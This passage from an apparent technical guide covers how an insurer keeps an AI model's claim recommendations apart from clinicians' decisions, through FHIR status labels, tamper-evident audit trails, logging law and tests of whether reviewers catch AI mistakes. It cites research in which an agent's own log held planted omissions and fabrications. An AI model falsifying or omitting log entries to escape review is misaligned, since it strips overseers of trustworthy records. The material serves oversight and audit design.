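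Programmers often let a program ignore whatever it doesn't recognise, so that a small addition doesn't break every receiver. This is sensible for an extra field such as a fax number, but dangerous for any field that changes what the rest of the message means. The sender should mark those fields so that receivers know they can't skip them.

### Corrections

A correction should go to everyone who got the original, which is possible only if the sender kept a list of recipients. In January 2026, a warning to stay indoors that was meant for two blocks in Denver went to phones across the city. The emergency centre cancelled it within moments, but its director explained in Denver7's *Here’s what caused that shelter-in-place alert* that after a cancellation, the centre could no longer message only the people who had received the warning. It didn't send a follow-up because that would have gone to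 the whole city, including people who had never seen the warning.

A correction also has to identify exactly what it corrects. In April 2026, residents of Belton, Missouri, received an automatic message at 5:21 p.m. saying that a tornado warning was no longer in effect. The National Weather Service recorded a tornado on the ground from 5:19 to 5:24. The county's emergency board found that the weather service had cancelled the warning for one area but not others, according to KSHB 41's *Cass County Emergency Services Board makes adjustments to weather alerts*. The board has since stopped sending all-clear messages automatically.

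The insurer can avoid both problems if each message contains the request number, the decision number and, for a correction, the number of the decision it replaces:

```
message:      decision_recorded
request:      417, version 1
decision:     no. 2, approved
replaces:     decision no. 1, denied
sent to:      letter program, claims program, doctor's office
confirmed by: letter program, claims program
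```

In this version of the story, a clinician first denied the scan and another clinician reversed the denial on appeal. The doctor's office hasn't confirmed the correction after a day, so someone at the insurer phones the receptionist. Phoning every office that doesn't confirm would be expensive, but the insurer can call only about corrections that turn a refusal into an approval, since those are when a patient may be missing treatment.

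At Kenwood the cancellation apparently went to every original recipient, but it still failed because one person overlooked it. A cancellation sent this way also doesn't reach anyone who received a forwarded copy of the alert. The inspector general also warned that the school district loses control of the notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The students' lawyers therefore want the software to log each cancellation in the police dispatch system, and they want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. This is a better safeguard than another message to the principal because it works even if everyone before the dispatcher missed the cancellation. The insurer's letter program makes the same kind of check by comparing version numbers just before mailing a refusal.

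### Exports, dashboards and training labels

A recommendation can also be mistaken for a decision after a routine export. For example, an analyst might export the day's 400 requests to a spreadsheet at noon, when clinicians have decided only half of them. The other 200 have an empty cell under "decision", and the analyst fills these with the model's suggestions so that the totals add up. By default, exports should leave out the recommendations and show "pending review" for undecided requests, so that analysts see no blanks to fill and have no suggestions to copy into them.

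A dashboard can do harm even when nobody mistakes an individual patient's status. For example, a chart that counts the AI system's suggestions might show 400 denials in the morning. If clinicians approve 80 of those requests by evening, the number drops to 320. A manager who used the morning figure in a forecast may then see the 80 approvals as a problem to fix, which makes the forecast a target for the clinicians. The dashboard should therefore count decisions and show the number of pending requests beside them.

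The most lasting damage occurs when recommendations end up as training labels, the answers from which a new model learns. Suppose the current model misses physiotherapy notes whenever they arrive as a scan. In one month the insurer receives 100 such requests, and all 100 patients should get their treatment. The model suggests denying every one. Clinicians have reviewed and approved 30 when someone exports the data, and the export fills in "denied" for the other 70. The developers then train a new model, which for simplicity learns the commonest answer for each kind of request:

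| Rows used for training | Approved | Denied | New model's suggestion for scans | Matches with the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30 | 70 | Deny | 70% |
| Only the 30 that clinicians decided | 30 | 0 | Approve | 100% |

The model in the top row is wrong about all 100 patients, but it matches 70% of the labels. A perfect model would match only 30%, so developers who compared the two on this data would keep the bad one. As long as clinicians have reviewed fewer than half of these requests by each monthly export, "denied" remains the most common label and retraining never corrects the mistake.

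Not all real models learn this crudely. One that reproduced the proportions in its data would suggest 70 denials per 100 requests after one round, 49 after two and 34 after three, so the clinicians' corrections would slowly fix the model. But the mistake would still be harming patients months after clinicians first noticed it. The photo line-ups in Jacksonville are circular in a similar way, because the software's choice shapes the evidence that seems to confirm it.

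The insurer's developers should filter out automatic approvals as well as undecided requests when they train the next model. The `decision` table gains 600 automatic approvals a day, which no person has checked. If the model wrongly approves 2% of them, keeping them would train the next model on 12 wrong answers a day. The developers can find the automatic approvals by the rule's name in `decided_by`.

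Throwing out all the automatic approvals would leave data made up almost entirely of requests that the model had recommended refusing. The developers can instead keep the random 5% of automatic approvals that clinicians already review, which is 30 a day, and count each one 20 times to represent all 600. For the reviewed cases, the best label is usually the answer that the clinician gave before seeing the model's output, because the model influenced that answer least, unless she later corrected it or it was overturned on appeal.

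### Preliminary and final results in FHIR

Hospitals have long had to share results before anyone has finished checking them, because a doctor in an emergency can't always wait. FHIR, the health data standard, therefore requires a status on every observation, its record of a single measurement or finding. "Preliminary" means the data may be incomplete or unverified, and "final" means the observation is complete. A later change makes the status "amended" or "corrected", and another code marks records entered in error.

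Suppose the patient from request 417 has the MRI scan, and the hospital's AI system drafts a finding. A shortened version of the record might look like this:

```
resourceType:    Observation
meta.security:   AIAST
status:          preliminary
value:           spinal canal narrowed between L4 and L5
```

A radiologist then looks at the images and changes the status to "final". Until then, the surgeon's software can display the finding but shouldn't book an operation because of it. A search for the patient's observations returns both preliminary and final ones by default, so the software's developer has to remember to filter by status.

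The word "preliminary" can also mean different things within FHIR. In a diagnostic report, which groups several findings, it means that someone has verified the early results, and the code for unverified data is "partial". A developer who copies "preliminary" from the observation to the report would mark an unchecked AI finding as verified. For the insurer's own answers, the closest equivalent to a preliminary result is a claim response with the outcome "queued" and no decision.

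FHIR handles unknown statuses with **modifier elements**, fields that can change the meaning of the rest of the record. A program that uses the record must account for their effect. If it can't handle a value in one, it may reject the record but must not ignore the field. A program can skip ordinary fields, such as a clinic's fax number, but not an observation's status, which is a modifier element. The insurer's letter program needed this way to tell which fields it could safely skip.

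### What the AIAST label shows

The AIAST code in the example stands for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide that is still in development, requires it on every record that AI has influenced. The hospital can also put it on a single element, such as the diagnosis code when that is all the AI system added to a doctor's report. An optional second record, called Provenance, can hold details such as the model's version, its input and the person who verified the output.

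The label is easy to add because it takes a few lines and sits in the same place in every kind of record. However, its meaning has already changed. In the draft that HL7 put to a vote in January 2026, a label on the record meant that AI had influenced the whole record, and HL7 recommended it for records written completely by AI. In the current working version, it means that AI produced or changed at least some part of the record. A program built for the draft would therefore treat a doctor's report containing one AI-generated code as if AI had written it.

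The label also can't show whether anyone has reviewed the record. The current guide states this, and the January draft mentions experiments with extra codes, partly for this reason. When the radiologist finalises the MRI finding, the AIAST label stays because AI influenced the record. The surgeon therefore needs the status to know whether the finding is settled and the label to know where it came from. Even together, they don't prove that a person reviewed the finding, since a badly configured program could set the status to "final". The Provenance record could name the radiologist, but it is optional, so its absence doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the finding.

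The label also doesn't require a receiver to do anything. Programs that follow the guide must be able to recognise it, but FHIR doesn't class it as a modifier element, so other programs may ignore it. The label on a single element is an ordinary extension, which they may also ignore. One argument for this leniency is that doctors might lose access to good test results if every old hospital system had to reject records with an unfamiliar AI label.

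The label may also become too common to be useful. HL7 defines AI broadly enough to include any program logic that might change how someone later understands the data, from summarising notes to interpreting images. If nearly every record in a hospital eventually carries AIAST, doctors will pay little attention to it. The guide also doesn't yet cover HL7's older message formats, which many laboratories still use. When a hospital converts the MRI finding into one of those formats, it can keep the "preliminary" status because an equivalent code exists, but there is no agreed place for AIAST.

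## Keeping a record from which each decision can be reconstructed

Labels and statuses help other systems treat a result correctly when it arrives, but they are less help nine months later, when the patient from request 418 complains that the insurer refused her treatment and asks who decided. By then the clinician has forgotten the case, the insurer has replaced the model, and the developer who built the review screen has left.

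The insurer can answer her if it has kept an **audit trail**, a time-ordered record of who or what did what to a case, which later changes cannot erase. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug makers, defines it as a record that allows "reconstruction of the course of events". For the insurer, this means that an employee who had nothing to do with the case can show from the records alone:

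- what information the insurer had
- what the model recommended
- what the reviewer saw and did
- which rules applied at the time
- what the insurer sent out, and to whom

### The trail for request 417

A full trail of the day on which a clinician, Dr. Weber, overrode the model and approved the MRI scan in request 417 could look like this, with a fingerprint after each document:

```
No.  Time      Who or what         What happened
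 1   09:02:14  Doctor's office     Submitted request, version 1:
                                   scan 4be1, referral 90c7, notes d25a
 2   09:03:01  Model's program     Recommendation no. 1: suggests denial,
                                   no physiotherapy found;
                                   scan 4be1 not evaluated
                                   (model 3.2, prompt 14, coverage rule v3)
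 3   09:03:01  Finalising program  Automatic approval rule v5 not met:
                                   pending review
 4   09:03:02  Finalising program  Sent "pending review" to doctor's office
 5   15:28:20  Dr. Weber           Opened version 1 on screen layout 22;
                                   recommendation hidden
 6   15:29:05  Dr. Weber           Opened scan 4be1, pages 1 to 6
 7   15:36:40  Dr. Weber           Opened notes d25a
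 8   15:40:12  Dr. Weber           Decision no. 1: approved,
                                   coverage rule v3;
                                   reason: physiotherapy documented
                                   (authority: clinician, all outcomes)
 9   15:40:13  Finalising program  Sent decision no. 1 to letter program,
                                   claims program and doctor's office
10   15:41:30  Letter program      Mailed approval letter, text 6f02
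```

Dr. Weber and the model disagreed because she opened the scanned attachment, which the model hadn't evaluated (lines 2 and 6). Line 5 shows that she decided without seeing the recommendation. She also didn't open the referral letter, since no line records it. That hardly matters for an approval, but it could have mattered a great deal if she had denied the scan.

The `recommendation` and `decision` tables already hold much of lines 2 and 8. The trail adds what happened between the recommendation and the decision, and what the insurer sent out. It can be a separate log alongside the two tables, so the insurer doesn't have to work out each status from events. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with spatial data, has a similar list for each human authorisation, including the person's role, the evidence they viewed and the exact revision they authorised.

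### Corrections as new entries

In append-only storage, programs can add entries but can't change or delete existing ones. If Dr. Weber had clicked the wrong reason, the correction would be added as line 11, marked "corrects line 8", and line 8 would stay as it was. Similarly, when a drug maker excludes a faulty laboratory result, the FDA expects it to keep the original result in the record, along with the investigation that justified the exclusion.

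This restriction protects the trail from well-meant cleanup and from programs that overwrite old values. It offers little protection against a database administrator, who can usually turn it off, and none if a program never writes the entry.

### Chained hashes

A hash chain makes later changes visible. "Hash" is the technical name for the fingerprint, and changing even one letter of the text produces a completely different one. In a chain, the program computes each entry's hash from its content, its position and the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from request 417, with invented hashes of four characters (real ones usually have 64):

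| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model suggests denial | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Dr. Weber opens the scan | a41f | 7c90 |
| 3 | Dr. Weber approves | 7c90 | e2b8 |

Suppose a developer wants to hide the model's mistake and changes entry 1 to "Model suggests approval". A checking program recomputes the hash of entry 1 and gets 5d03, which doesn't match the stored a41f. The developer can replace a41f with 5d03, but entry 2 still contains a41f as its previous hash. Correcting that changes the hash of entry 2, which then no longer matches the previous hash stored in entry 3, and so on to the end of the log.

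In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small program of this kind by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries in 2,000 trials. The check detected every change, as expected from the mathematics. Adding an entry took about 22 millionths of a second. If the insurer writes ten entries per request, or 10,000 a day, adding them to the chain would take roughly a quarter of a second of computing time daily. Checking a year of entries would take about half a minute.

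Someone with full control of the log can change entry 1 and recompute everything after it in moments, and the new chain will pass the check. They can also delete entries from the end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a tool that filters what AI assistants see on a user's screen, even accepts an empty log.

The remedy in *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening AI-designed DNA, is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. The insurer could send both to its outside auditor every evening. If somebody later rewrites Tuesday's entries, the hash at that position will differ from the one the auditor received. The second copy needs to be outside the company because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, when an organisation runs its own log, anyone relying on the log still has to trust that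 organisation. Someone could still rewrite Tuesday's entries before the evening update, so an insurer worried about this could send the hash every hour.

#### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged, and it protects false entries as well as true ones. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid digital signature likewise shows who signed a record and that it hasn't changed since, but not that it is complete or true.

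The insurer can find missing entries by comparing the logs of different programs. If the letter program mailed 322 refusals on Wednesday and the trail contains only 320 denials, two of the letters have no recorded decision. Doctors' offices also have copies of what they received, and the insurer can't alter those copies.

### Snapshots of the documents and the screen

A hash in the trail proves which document the model received, but nobody can reconstruct the document from it, so the insurer has to keep the scan in its document storage. If someone later replaces the scan with a clearer copy, the new file's hash won't match the 4be1 recorded in the trail. Nakrani recommends this arrangement for confidential files because it avoids putting a copy of them in the trail.

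Other inputs change over time, such as whether the patient is insured. The program has to copy their values into the audit trail when it uses them, because the membership database will probably show something different by the time anyone reviews the decision.

The insurer can record what the clinician saw by storing either a screenshot or the layout's version number and the data displayed. The version number and data take less space, but someone may have to get two-year-old software running again to see whether "Deny" was preselected. A screenshot shows this directly. At 200 kilobytes each, 400 screenshots a day take up only 80 megabytes, though each is another copy of a patient's medical details. It seems worth keeping screenshots for denials and only the version number and data for approvals. Neither method records which part of the screen the clinician read.

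### Versions of the model, the prompt and the rules

Suppose the coverage rule required four weeks of physiotherapy when Dr. Weber approved the scan, and the insurer raised this to six weeks in January. A manager who checks her decision against today's rule will think she made a mistake. Line 8 prevents this by naming "Coverage rule v3", provided the insurer still has version 3.

Many health plans can show that someone looked at a case, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*. The article comes from a vendor, CureIS Healthcare, and gives no figures. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same difficulty at an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To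 investigate, the bank needs the model's version, the prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the settings and the name of whoever approved them. In practice these are often scattered across configuration files, developers' tools and emails.

Recording the model's name isn't enough, because many vendors offer a general name that points to whichever version is newest. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI for public services, repeated some tests five months later under such a name, and so couldn't separate the effects of different settings from changes over time. Kainan and Hershman's format therefore has separate fields for the model that the program requested and the model that answered.

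Even if the insurer records every version, it may not get the same answer when it runs the model again, because models often choose their words partly at random. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, adds that reusing the same random numbers may not be enough, because the result can also depend on how the server groups requests. The insurer should therefore store the original output and treat a rerun as a rough check.

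Even a complete record may not show why the system gave a particular output. Mahale simulated a simple process in which one step retrieved information and a later step acted on it, then applied two reasonable methods for finding the step responsible for the outcome. One method looked for the point where the outcome became inevitable, and the other looked for the step whose choice changed the outcome. The methods picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs. An insurer that blames a wrong recommendation on its document search should therefore explain which kind of responsibility it means.

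### What a name and a timestamp prove

If the audit trail for request 418 contained only "denied, Dr. Weber, 4:10 p.m.", it would show that somebody using Dr. Weber's login clicked a button at that time. It would not show whether she had studied the file or even opened it. Drug makers have had this problem for years. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2018), FDA inspectors have found production records signed by people who hadn't done the review, and records of work that nobody had done. Some companies had switched off their audit trails.

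*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and times are not enough when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording when authority passes from one to the other, where a person checks the work, and who owns the final decision. For the insurer, these entries are the most useful:

| Entry | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
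| Documents opened | The clinician could have read the evidence | She may have opened a page without reading it |
| Time between opening and deciding | There was enough time for a review | She may have been on the telephone |
| First answer, before she saw the recommendation | She formed her own view | She may have guessed what the model suggested |
| Reason for the decision | Which facts she relied on | She may have pasted yesterday's sentence |
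| Authority and training on that day | She was allowed to decide either way | Her manager may have discouraged approvals |

Researchers also face the first weakness. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, participants could click to see more of a text. The author couldn't rule out that some had clicked only to see whether the button worked.

These entries are much better at showing that a review didn't happen than that it did. If Dr. Weber denied request 418 eight seconds after opening it and looked at no attachments, she can't have examined the file. If she spent 11 minutes and opened everything, she probably did examine it, but the trail would look the same if she had clicked through the pages while thinking about something else. The insurer can use the trail to find decisions it needs to redo, but should be cautious about presenting it to a court as proof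 of careful judgement. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such measurements with a close reading of individual cases. For example, a second clinician at the insurer could read the file on request 418 and check whether Dr. Weber's reason fits it.

### Gaming, staff monitoring and patients' data

Clinicians will learn what the insurer measures. If a manager ranks them by minutes per review, the slowest will look the most careful, and some will leave files open during lunch to lengthen their times. The insurer can reduce this by not setting targets for review times and by using them only to find reviews that were impossibly short.

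The same entries also allow close monitoring of staff. Lines 5 to 8 record what Dr. Weber did over 12 minutes, and a year of such entries would show when she slows down in the afternoon or comes back late from a break. One software team in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) set up logging for its AI product in about 32 hours of work, but the log identified only the customer's organisation, not the person who checked the output. Identifying that person would have meant changing how people log in and might have conflicted with their privacy.

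*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording public input into AI projects, warns that signatures can expose people to coercion, and allows pseudonyms. The insurer could likewise write "reviewer 12" in the trail and keep the list of names elsewhere, with access only for appeals and investigations. This would stop managers from casually browsing the names, though a determined manager could still identify reviewer 12 from the duty roster.

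Privacy law may require the insurer to delete patient data that the hash chain seems to make permanent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, avoids this conflict by encrypting the details of each entry and using only their hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted details and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes the check because the hashes haven't changed.

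A hash of a short text can still reveal the text. If a field contains one of 50 possible diagnoses, anyone can compute all 50 hashes and see which one matches. The program should therefore add a long random number to each text before computing the hash, and erase that number when it erases the text.

After the erasure, the insurer can still prove that a clinician denied request 418 on a certain day, but not why. So it has to choose how long it wants to be able to explain each decision. It could erase the page-by-page entries for approvals after a few months, since approvals are rarely disputed. It needs to keep the entries for denials much longer. In the Cigna lawsuit, both sides were still gathering evidence four years after the denials.

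### Legal requirements for logs

The EU's AI Act has separate duties to create logs and to keep them. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and those logs must identify the people who verified the results. It doesn't explicitly require the reviewer's name for other high-risk systems.

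*Article 19* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws may set a different period. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove that reviewers meet these requirements. It suggests recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, and when and to whom they must pass a case on.

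These duties start with the act's oversight rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Mahale points out that the act's right to an explanation of certain decisions has applied since 2 August 2026, so people can already ask for explanations that depend on logs the act doesn't yet require anyone to keep. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) found that laws requiring traceable decisions don't specify a format for the record, so each developer has to invent one.

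A log can also meet the recording duty and still be poor evidence of oversight, as *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues. The trail for request 417 would probably be an example if it lacked lines 5 to 7.

Colorado requires records to be kept for much longer. Under Senate Bill 26-189, deployers must keep records for at least three years after each decision if they are reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. These may include the system's version numbers and lists of changes. Someone who receives an adverse decision can also ask which version the organisation used. At the insurer, the law mainly affects hiring, where entries recording time, authority and evidence would also help to rebut Colorado's presumption of influence.

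In the UK, the data protection regulator's audit toolkit covers the reviewer more directly. Under ICO's *Human review*, organisations are expected to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. The toolkit also includes logging human review decisions generally, including what the reviewer considered. Logging only overrides would create the same imbalance as the Home Office's reject button, since reviewers would have to explain only disagreement. The toolkit describes ways to meet the regulator's expectations and isn't itself a law.

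The oldest and most detailed of these rules is Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which covers electronic records that the FDA requires, for instance from makers of drugs and medical devices. Under eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, computers must record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and changes may not obscure earlier entries. Companies must keep this audit trail for at least as long as the record it describes. The FDA doesn't currently enforce all of the audit-trail provisions, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), but the underlying record-keeping rules for each product still apply.

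Part 11 also requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship (eCFR, *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*). The rule doesn't cover the insurer's decisions, but the insurer could easily adopt it. Dr. Weber's entry could then read "reviewed the file and decided", while a supervisor who only releases the day's letters would sign as "released, files not reviewed". A hurried clinician could still sign the first statement without reading the file, but she would be signing a specific false claim.

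## Testing whether the separation holds in use

A log records only what has already happened, and some of the insurer's safeguards may never have been used. If the model has never crashed, the log can't show whether a crash would send requests to a clinician or approve them all. The insurer therefore has to cause such failures on purpose. It also has the harder task of measuring whether its clinicians catch the model's mistakes.

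### Trying to break the rule

The technical tests should run on a copy of the insurer's system filled with invented patients, because a successful attempt on the live system could deny somebody treatment.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Log in as the model's program and add a denial to `decision` | The database refuses and logs the attempt |
| Record a denial in the name of the automatic approval rule | The database refuses, because the rule may only approve |
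| Switch the model off and submit 1,000 requests | All 1,000 are pending review, marked "not evaluated" |
| Leave a request untouched until its deadline has passed | It stays pending, and a supervisor gets an alert |
| Change a request while a clinician has it open, then press "Deny" | The program doesn't save the denial and shows her the change |
| Send "suggests denial" to every downstream system | No letter, no payment, no cancelled appointment |
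| Search all programs, reports and exports for the recommendation field | Only programs on an approved list use it |

A refusal is informative only if the same action succeeds for someone authorised to do it. If the test database is offline, the model's attempt to record a denial will fail, and a tester could mistake that for a pass. The tester should therefore also record a denial through the finalising program with a clinician's login, and check that it succeeds.

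For the deadline test, developers can move the copy's clock forward instead of waiting. They should move it past a weekend and the end of a month, since old cleanup programs often run only at those times. After sending the recommendation to the downstream systems, they need to wait at least a day, because the letter program runs only at noon. Some recipients are people, and testing how they respond requires a drill. In Baltimore County, a drill could have shown whether principals would wait for the safety staff to check an alert.

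A text search finds every program that mentions `recommendation`, but it misses an analyst's copy of the same data named `ai_flag`. To check for such copies, a tester can submit two invented requests that are identical except for the recommendation, which is "suggests denial" for one and "inconclusive" for the other. Both go to a clinician, so until she decides, they should produce the same letters and messages and appear in the same places in reports. If they don't, a program the search missed is probably using the recommendation.

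The first three tests can run every night. The others are worth repeating whenever the insurer adds a receiver, changes a permission or installs a new model.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Suppose 20 of the day's 400 recommended denials (5%) are wrong. The clinicians catch 12 of them and mistakenly overturn four sound denials. They have overridden 16 recommendations, so the agreement rate is 96%, and eight wrong denials stand. Then the insurer installs a better model that is wrong in only four of 400 cases. The clinicians catch all four and overturn nothing else, and the agreement rate rises to 99%.

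| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Sound denials overturned | Agreement | Wrong denials that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, current model | 20 | 12 | 4 | 96% | 8 |
| Overriding 16 cases at random | 20 | about 1 | about 15 | 96% | about 19 |
| Careful, better model | 4 | 4 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Rubber-stamping, current model | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Rubber-stamping, better model | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 4 |

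An auditor who treated agreement above 98% as a warning sign would investigate the best team in the table along with the rubber-stampers, and miss the team that overrides at random. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be worse, because clinicians could meet it by overturning sound denials.

Statisticians often correct agreement for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared automatic labels of AI agents' behaviour with a human reviewer's. For the label recording whether an agent had verified its work, kappa was only 0.29 despite high raw agreement, because 75 of the 81 human labels were negative. Another label had a kappa of 1, but all the agreement came from 67 cases in which the reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed them in one step. Kappa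 isn't useful for the insurer's 400 cases, because the model suggests denial in every one. Any clinician who overrides even one denial therefore gets a kappa of zero, however well she chooses which to override.

Override rates are more useful for comparing clinicians with each other, provided the software assigns requests at random. A clinician who handles only knee braces can't be fairly compared with colleagues who handle other requests. With random assignment, each of 12 clinicians gets about 670 recommended denials in 20 working days and, at the average rate, overrides 27. Chance is unlikely to explain a clinician overriding only six, so a second clinician should read some of her files. She may be right, if her colleagues are overturning sound denials.

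The insurer should also calculate these rates separately for recommended approvals and recommended denials. A combined rate would hide whether reviewers check one group less carefully than the other. The ICO found this habit among recruiting managers, who often looked properly only at high-scoring candidates.

### Time, appeals and second reviews

An impossibly short review time is a clear warning, but a change in the average is ambiguous. Suppose the average review time falls from 12 minutes to 8 after a model update. The new model may make fewer mistakes, or the clinicians may trust it too much.

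Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out what too much trust costs. In this mathematical model, a reviewer searches for an error that takes κ minutes to find on average, and stops when further searching no longer seems worthwhile. A reviewer who believes that the AI errs *m* times less often than it does will stop too early. Once the later cost of the missed errors is included, the loss per task is

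κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes

With κ = 5 and *m* = 10, the measured saving is about 12 minutes, but the real result is a loss of 33.5 minutes. The formula applies only when the AI errs often enough that even the over-trusting reviewer checks something. Lijo also tested the idea on an AI reviewer checking short briefs with nine figures each. When the reviewer was told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

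Reviewers can also be busy without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others. The insurer would therefore learn little by asking clinicians how sure they are.

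Reversals on appeal involve a fresh look at the case. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers 19 organisations that run private Medicare plans. In June 2024 these organisations denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the organisations reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. For denials by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, the reversal rate was 97%. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had been refused care they needed, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

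Out of 100 denials, 18 were appealed and about 17 were reversed. The share of all denials that would have been reversed on appeal is therefore between about 17%, if none of the other 82 would have succeeded, and about 99%, if all of them would have.

Reversal rates also depend on the appeals process. Insurers in several federal programmes had to post their rates for 2025 online, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the largest insurers' rates. Private Medicare plans reversed 67% of appealed denials, compared with 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that when a Medicare plan upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the plan to review the appeal more carefully. KFF also points out that insurers needn't publish the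 number of appeals, so a reversal rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that there were none.

A reversal may also be due to a document that the doctor's office forgot to send the first time. The insurer should therefore record whether each successful appeal contained new evidence. If it didn't, the first clinician probably made a mistake, but if it did, the insurer may need to ask for documents more clearly.

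Blind second review can find wrong denials without relying on appeals, which few people file. A second clinician decides a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision, and a third settles any disagreement. If the insurer does this for 20 of each day's denials, the reviews take four hours a day and cover 400 denials in 20 working days. With eight wrong denials standing each day, the sample should contain about eight wrong denials, which would put the true rate of wrong denials between roughly 1% and 4%. All three clinicians can still miss the same error if they share a blind spot or if the same page is missing from the records they see.

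The second reviewer has to be blind. In RADPEER, an American programme in which a second doctor rereads a random share of scans, the two doctors usually disagree in under 10% of cases. But *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* notes that the second doctor knows the first reading and may even be a subordinate of the first doctor. Disagreements also vary in importance. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* describes a study of abdominal scans in which 17% of readings differed but only 3% led to a change in treatment. The insurer should count the disagreements that would change what a patient gets.

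Few organisations seem to publish results from this kind of check, but the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does. It uses a model to look for fraud in requests for an early payment of Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff review a mixture of requests that the model flagged and requests from a control group, without seeing a risk score or being told which are which. For 2024–25, the department found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. Deference to the model is unlikely to explain this result, since staff didn't know which requests it had flagged. However, DWP counts a referral as correct whenever an employee refuses the payment, so the model would also appear effective if it wrongly flagged the same kinds of requests that staff wrongly refuse.

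### Seeded cases

A **seeded case** is a test case with a recommendation known to be wrong, put in the queue to see whether reviewers catch the error. For example, the insurer invents a patient whose physiotherapy notes are on page five of a scan, and attaches the recommendation "suggests denial". Unlike the other measures, this one uses cases where the insurer already knows the right answer.

A small test gives only a vague result. If clinicians catch a share *p* of *n* seeded cases, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is approximately

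*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 39% to 81%, so they may be missing most mistakes or only one in five. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. The formula for these intervals doesn't work if reviewers catch all 20, because it gives an interval with no width. In that case, the exact calculation Lijo uses for zero failures shows they could still be missing up to 14% of mistakes.

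At ten a day, 200 seeded cases take 20 working days and 40 hours of clinicians' time, which costs $6,000. Two hundred cases are enough to judge the review as a whole, but each of the 12 clinicians gets only about 17 of them, so the individual scores are as imprecise as in the small test.

The insurer also needs to know how many sound denials the clinicians overturn, because a clinician who approves every request will catch every seeded case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which psychologists count hits and false alarms separately. To measure how often clinicians overturn sound denials, the insurer can add invented requests that should be denied, or use the disagreements from blind second review.

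#### Evidence from radiology and airports

Seeded cases belong in the ordinary queue, because people do better when they know they are taking a test. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a study that mixed 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same images in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but all six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

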